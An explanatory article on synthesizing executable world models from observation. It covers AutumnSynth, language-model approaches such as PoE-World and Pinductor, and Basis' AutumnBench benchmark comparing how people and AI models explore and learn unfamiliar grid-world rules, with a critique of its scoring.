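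The accuracy results are mixed. The Apperception Engine's theories predicted all the held-out frames for three of ten recordings, and Evans and colleagues confirmed that one of those three theories was correct for Sokoban maps of any size. That theory describes what each move does but not when a move is possible, so it doesn't include the rule that a second block can stop the first. AutumnSynth scored 100% on the EMPA version but 73.3% on its own version. The comparison shows that AutumnSynth can handle longer recordings and larger boards, since the Apperception Engine's board had only 4 by 4 squares, but it is weak evidence about which system searches faster.

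### Letting a language model write the program

Since 2024, several groups have replaced much of this hand-built search with language models, which can propose plausible code because they were trained on so much of it. In GIF-MCTS, an early example by Nicola Dainese and colleagues, a language model writes a world model in code, guided by a tree search. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) cites AutumnSynth as a notable forerunner and points out that models written in a general-purpose language such as Python can cover a wider range of domains.

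Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, extended the approach to Atari games. Their language model writes hundreds of small Python programs, called experts, each of which predicts one aspect of the next frame. For example, one might predict that the player dies after touching a skull. PoE-World multiplies their predictions together:

p(next frame | history) ∝ Πᵢ pᵢ(next frame | history)^θᵢ

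The weight θᵢ determines how much expert i affects the prediction. PoE-World adjusts the weights to fit the recorded frames and discards experts whose weights are very low. Because the predictions are probabilities, PoE-World can represent chance, although *CASSANDRA* (2026) notes that nobody had tested it in complex random environments. It has no latent variables, but each expert can use the whole history, so in principle an expert could count past coins and shots. Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose this design because a new latent variable would change the input of every expert. This is less of a problem for AutumnSynth, since an on-clause that doesn't mention the new variable stays the same.

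PoE-World learned from demonstrations of fewer than 1,000 frames per game. In Montezuma's Revenge, a planner using its model collected the first key and scored 100 points, while every other method in the comparison scored zero. In Pong, the planner lost by about 12 points on average. PoE-World also relied on an object detector that Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. A world model may not be necessary for winning at Pong. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model wrote a program that chooses the moves directly. The program won by 18 points, but it doesn't predict what would happen after a different move.

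*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) points out that GIF-MCTS and most similar methods assume that the learner can see everything relevant. Its own method, Pinductor, drops that assumption, which brings it closer to AutumnSynth's central problem. A language model writes programs for how a world starts, how it changes, what the player sees and what earns a reward. Pinductor then simulates many possible hidden states and gives more weight to those whose predictions resemble the recorded observations. It scores the programs by how well these states fit, and the language model revises the code where the predictions were furthest off. A prediction that is nearly right gets partial credit, whereas in AutumnSynth an event either matches or doesn't.

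With ten recordings and three more episodes of play, Pinductor won 83% of episodes in a grid world called Lava and 80% in one called Four Rooms. The language model's first attempt, without revision, won only 8% and 5%. In a block-stacking world, Pinductor won 60%, compared with 100% for a similar method that could see the hidden states during training. Six and colleagues traced part of the gap to the recordings, which hadn't established what the gripper does at the end of the row. This is the same kind of failure as the missing diagonal motion in Magnets.

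Pinductor still needs help from people. Six and colleagues chose the ten recordings by hand to cover the informative parts of each task and wrote a measure of how similar two observations are. They also gave the language model a list of the state's components, such as the player's position and the object being carried. AutumnSynth gets no such list and has to discover that a hidden variable is needed. The language model was also inconsistent, writing an exactly correct model of the block-stacking world for only 36% of 50 identical requests.

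Coding agents, which can write, run and revise programs, need even less preparation for each game. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent with no game-specific instructions or code played ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games. It wrote a Python model of each game, checked it against everything it had observed, simplified it and used it to plan. The agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 8 with GPT-5.4. These scores measure success at playing, not the accuracy of its Python models.

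*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) questions whether writing an executable world model is always worthwhile, since maintaining it takes time and an inaccurate one can mislead the agent. Checking the model is also difficult. OPINE-World tests whether each candidate reproduces the recorded changes exactly, much as AutumnSynth does, but a program can pass that test and still be wrong about unrecorded situations.

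## What has Basis built on Autumn since 2023?

When Basis announced AutumnSynth in February 2023, it named active learning, in which the system chooses its own experiments instead of relying on a player, as an important next step. Basis also planned to move from simulated worlds to the real world, and to treat program synthesis as probabilistic inference, so that a system could weigh many possible programs against the evidence instead of stopping at the first one that fits. The main published result since then is AutumnBench, a set of Autumn worlds that tests how well people and AI models learn unfamiliar rules by experimenting.

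### A robot for everyday devices

Basis' *Autumn2*, a project plan from May 2023, describes a robot arm that would experiment on everyday devices to work out how they function. The plan is an unfinished draft, and some sections still contain the template's questions. It proposes building a new language that can represent continuous time and space, a synthesis algorithm, a physical test environment and a way to evaluate the results.

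The robot would choose experiments by Bayesian optimal experiment design, picking the action likely to reveal the most about which model is correct. But it can't propose pressing a button until its model of the device includes buttons. Basis planned to begin with recordings of a person operating the devices through the robot. It worried that the robotics might distract from discovering models.

The models would be "polystructural", Basis' term for several linked models of the same thing. *Emulating intuitive scientific discovery*, an undated Basis project page, gives the example of a light switch, which can be described as a simple cause that turns a light on, as an electrical circuit, or as a solid object that a hand has to move. People change descriptions as a task requires. Basis wanted information to pass between the models, so that a system told that the switch is off would revise what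 it expects its sensors to detect. An Autumn program, by contrast, describes its world only as objects on a grid.

Evaluation would also be harder than in the original project, because a real device has no source program to compare with the synthesized one. The draft does not settle what would count as the right model of a device. Basis does not appear to have published an Autumn2 language or any results from the robot.

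### Project MARA

Basis continued this research in Project MARA (Modeling, Abstraction, and Reasoning Agents). Warrier, who joined Basis as a trainee in August 2024 and led the work on AutumnBench, describes the project's aim as AI capable of everyday scientific discovery through experiments and abstract reasoning.

MARA is about world models, representations of how an environment works that help a learner predict, explain and plan. Basis says in a job advertisement that it is still very uncertain what counts as a world model and how to tell whether an agent has one. Another advertisement, *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning*, lists the project's immediate targets as AutumnBench, robotics benchmarks and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the grid puzzles that helped inspire Autumn. The longer-term goal is a system that can learn in many domains from about as much data and interaction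 as a person needs.

Basis also returned to the idea of a robot. By August 2025, its job advertisement *Research Scientist Robotics* described a new branch of MARA for agents that learn in the physical world. The advertisement also claims that MARA systems had solved previously withheld puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, but gives no scores.

### Explore first, then answer a question

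AutumnBench uses a general procedure called WorldTest, which Warrier and colleagues designed to test a learner's world model without looking inside the learner. The learner first explores a world with no score or goal. It can reset the world at any time, and it decides when to stop exploring. It then faces a related challenge with a definite goal, and is scored only on that challenge.

Formally, the procedure turns the original world M and some details ξ, such as a target arrangement of objects, into a test:

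(M, ξ) → (M′, R, H)

M′ is the challenge world, R is the scoring rule, and H is the number of steps in the test. M′ differs from M, for example because part of the grid is hidden or one of the rules changes.

The learner explores without rewards, knowing which type of test is coming but not the details. A learner who expects a planning test, for example, can use exploration to practice moving things around.

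Unlike the 2020 active discovery challenge, WorldTest doesn't require the learner to write a program. It can therefore compare very different learners, including people, who may understand a world well without being able to write down its rules.

AutumnBench has three types of test. The examples below show what each would involve in the Mario game, but none of them comes from the benchmark.

In **masked-frame prediction**, the learner steps through a recording in which a mask covers part of the later frames, then picks the hidden part of the last frame from six options. If the mask covered the space above Mario just after a click, the learner would have to know whether he still had a coin. A correct choice scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so random guessing averages about 0.17.

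**Change detection.** The learner plays a version of the world in which one rule changes partway through, and must identify the first frame that shows the change. For example, bullets might stop costing coins. The player could notice this only when Mario fired a shot that he shouldn't have been able to afford. Warrier and colleagues define the correct time, t\*, as the first step at which the observations would have been impossible under the original rules. An event that was merely unlikely doesn't count. For an answer t, the score is

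- 0 if t is earlier than t\* − 1;
- 1 if t is t\* − 1 or t\*;
- 1.377 / (1 − (t/t\*)e^(−t/t\*)) − 1.178 if t is later than t\*.

This rule is lenient toward late answers. If the change appears at step 20, answering 40 earns about 0.71, and even an extremely late answer earns about 0.2.

In the **planning** task, the learner sees target colors for part of the grid and must produce them by acting in the original world, which it can no longer reset. For example, clearing the enemy from the top of the Mario grid would require collecting a coin and then shooting at the right moment. The learner scores 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise.

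### The worlds and the players

Each of the 43 worlds has one test of each type, for a total of 129 problems. The worlds include Atari-style games, the strategy game Nim, and simplified natural processes. Most grids are 16 by 16 cells. Chance affects what happens in 17 of the worlds.

Autumn programs can combine chance with hidden state, as in a treasure hunt that Warrier and colleagues use as an example. The player moves a probe around the grid while a blue bar shows its approximate distance from the nearest treasure. The program randomly adds one to the reading, subtracts one or leaves it unchanged, so the player has to combine several readings to find a treasure. Each treasure stays hidden until the player clicks on the right cell.

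Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and gave each five problems of the same type, so that every problem received 20 attempts. The participants saw a colored grid that advanced three to eight times a second. The AI models received the grid as text, with a color name for each cell. They had no time limit on each step and could keep notes.

The original comparison used five models available in 2025. Warrier and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether the benchmark had become too easy for newer models. The table also includes an agent that chose its actions at random and had up to 1,000 steps to reach each planning target.

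| Learner | Change detection | Masked frames | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% | 15.7% |
| Random agent | – | 16.7% | 39.9% | – |

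People scored 90.2% overall and beat the five original models in every world and on every type of test. In 12 worlds, no model, including Opus 4.6, scored any points.

The random agent did better at planning than all five original models. It may have had many more steps than they used, so this doesn't show that random play is a better strategy. But the random agent reached the target every time in nine of the worlds, so success there is poor evidence that a learner understands the rules.

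Two of the original models, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen, also did very badly at change detection. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 9.5%. Every late answer earns about 20% or more, so it must have scored zero on more than half of the problems, either by reporting a change too early or by failing to finish the test. The same is true of Qwen.

Warrier and colleagues ranked the five models by cost per problem and found that scores rose with cost in 25 worlds but not in the other 18. They suggest that more computing power alone won't overcome the models' weaknesses. But the models differ in much more than computing power, so giving one model increasing amounts of time to think would be a better test. Many of the 18 worlds were also either very easy or very hard, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

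### How people and models explored

People used resets much more than the models did. Resets made up about 12.5% of their actions and waiting another 12.5%, while the two together accounted for less than 7% of every model's actions. People reset at least once in every world, but Claude 4 Sonnet never did so in 31 of the 43. (These percentages are only a rough guide, because the calculation counts distinct actions, so clicking the same cell ten times counts once.)

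A reset lets a player run a controlled experiment by repeating the same moves with one change and seeing what difference it makes. To look for this, Warrier and colleagues compared the actions just before and just after each reset. They scored the similarity by the longest series of actions that appeared in the same order in both, with 1 meaning an exact repeat. People averaged 0.64, and the models ranged from 0.19 to 0.36.

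Part of that difference may come from the interface. When a person did nothing, the game recorded a wait and moved on, whereas a model had to choose to wait. Long runs of automatic waits would make a person's actions before and after a reset look more alike. Warrier and colleagues also acknowledge they haven't shown that resets cause better scores. An experiment could test this by taking the reset button away from some people or requiring models to use it.

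One set of notes from Claude 4 Sonnet shows what can go wrong without a controlled experiment. The world contained a blue cell that moved by itself. Claude pressed the right arrow, saw the cell go left, and concluded that the controls were reversed. After more key presses, it came up with more complicated rules for what each arrow did. It never used the wait action while exploring. Waiting would have shown that the cell moved without any key press. In the test recording, the cell moved while the player did nothing, and Claude noticed that this differed from what it had seen earlier. Warrier and colleagues found that models often recognized such contradictions but still relied on their original rules when they answered.

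Limited exploration doesn't fully explain the low scores. Because every world is an Autumn program, Warrier and colleagues could count how many of its rules (on-clauses) each learner triggered. People triggered 92.5% of them on average, and the five models between 69% and 82.5%. Each model tended to score higher in worlds where it triggered more rules, although for Gemini 2.5 Pro the relationship was not statistically significant. But Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the rules and scored only 25.6%, so it had often seen a rule operate without learning it well enough to pass the test.

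Warrier and colleagues also measured how focused each learner's actions became, using a quantity called normalized perplexity:

(2^H − 1) / (K − 1)

H is the entropy of the recent actions, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and K is the number of different actions among them. The result is 1 if the learner uses all of those actions equally often and approaches 0 if it uses one almost exclusively. The value fell faster and ended lower for people, which Warrier and colleagues interpret as more effective learning. It could also fall because someone repeats an action out of boredom, so it is weaker evidence than the test scores.

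### How large is the human lead?

The figure of 90.2% is based on the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts at each problem, not on the average score of the 517 participants. Warrier and colleagues chose the 80th percentile to represent an engaged participant, because they reasoned that some people recruited online make little effort. Each AI model had only one attempt at each problem.

This choice can greatly raise the human score. On a problem scored 0 or 1, the 80th percentile is 1 if at least five of the 20 people succeed. If every participant had a 50% chance of solving every such problem, the average score would be 50%, but the combined score would be about 99%. The method removes people who tried and failed along with those who didn't try. A fairer comparison would use average scores for both people and models, or give each model 20 attempts and take its 80th percentile too.

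The five original models scored so low that people probably beat them by any reasonable measure. The size of people's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is much less certain. Nobody appears to have published an AutumnBench score for a later model, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how people compare with the best models of late 2026.

Scores also varied with the wording of the instructions. Warrier and colleagues tried four versions of the prompt on the 24 problems from eight worlds. Claude 4 Sonnet scored between 6% and 26%, doing best on the original prompt, while o3 ranged from 15% to 22% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 17% to 19%. With so few problems, chance could account for much of this variation. None of the prompts brought a model close to the human score, but small differences between models in the main table could easily depend on the prompt.

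To check whether AutumnBench measures something useful beyond grid worlds, Warrier and colleagues compared the models' rankings on it with their rankings on other tests. The AutumnBench ranking closely matched the one on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems (correlation 0.89), but had little relation to the one on a mathematics competition. This fits the idea that AutumnBench and software work both require learning how an unfamiliar system behaves, but a comparison of six models can't rule out other explanations, such as newer models being better at both.

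### From writing a program to using one

AutumnSynth has to produce a program, which its designers can read to find a missing rule. AutumnBench scores only what a learner does, so a low score could mean that the learner explored badly, misunderstood the rules, or understood them but couldn't plan.

Warrier and colleagues distinguished between some of these possibilities by testing an agent that could run the true Autumn program for every world as a simulator. The agent had nothing to learn, yet it scored well below people on all three types of test. Warrier and colleagues describe its results on masked frames and change detection as an upper limit for any system that works by predicting the next frame. This can't be a true limit, because an agent with a perfect simulator and enough computing time should do at least as well as an agent without one.

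The more likely problem is how the agent used its simulator. In planning, it looked no more than ten steps ahead, so it couldn't find longer solutions. In change detection, it acted at random and could fail to trigger the rule that had changed. Where chance was involved, its simulated runs could differ from the recording it was supposed to complete. Even with the correct program, a learner needs a good way to choose actions and draw conclusions from incomplete observations.

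No system that learns programs appears to have published results on AutumnBench. Yichao Liang, who also worked on PoE-World, contributed to explicit world-model baselines for the project, but the only such baseline in the paper is the simulator agent, which is given its programs and doesn't learn them. AutumnSynth couldn't run on the benchmark in its current form, even though the worlds are written in Autumn. It would need a way to choose experiments, a better way to model randomness for the 17 worlds that involve it, and a planner that could use the programs it learns.
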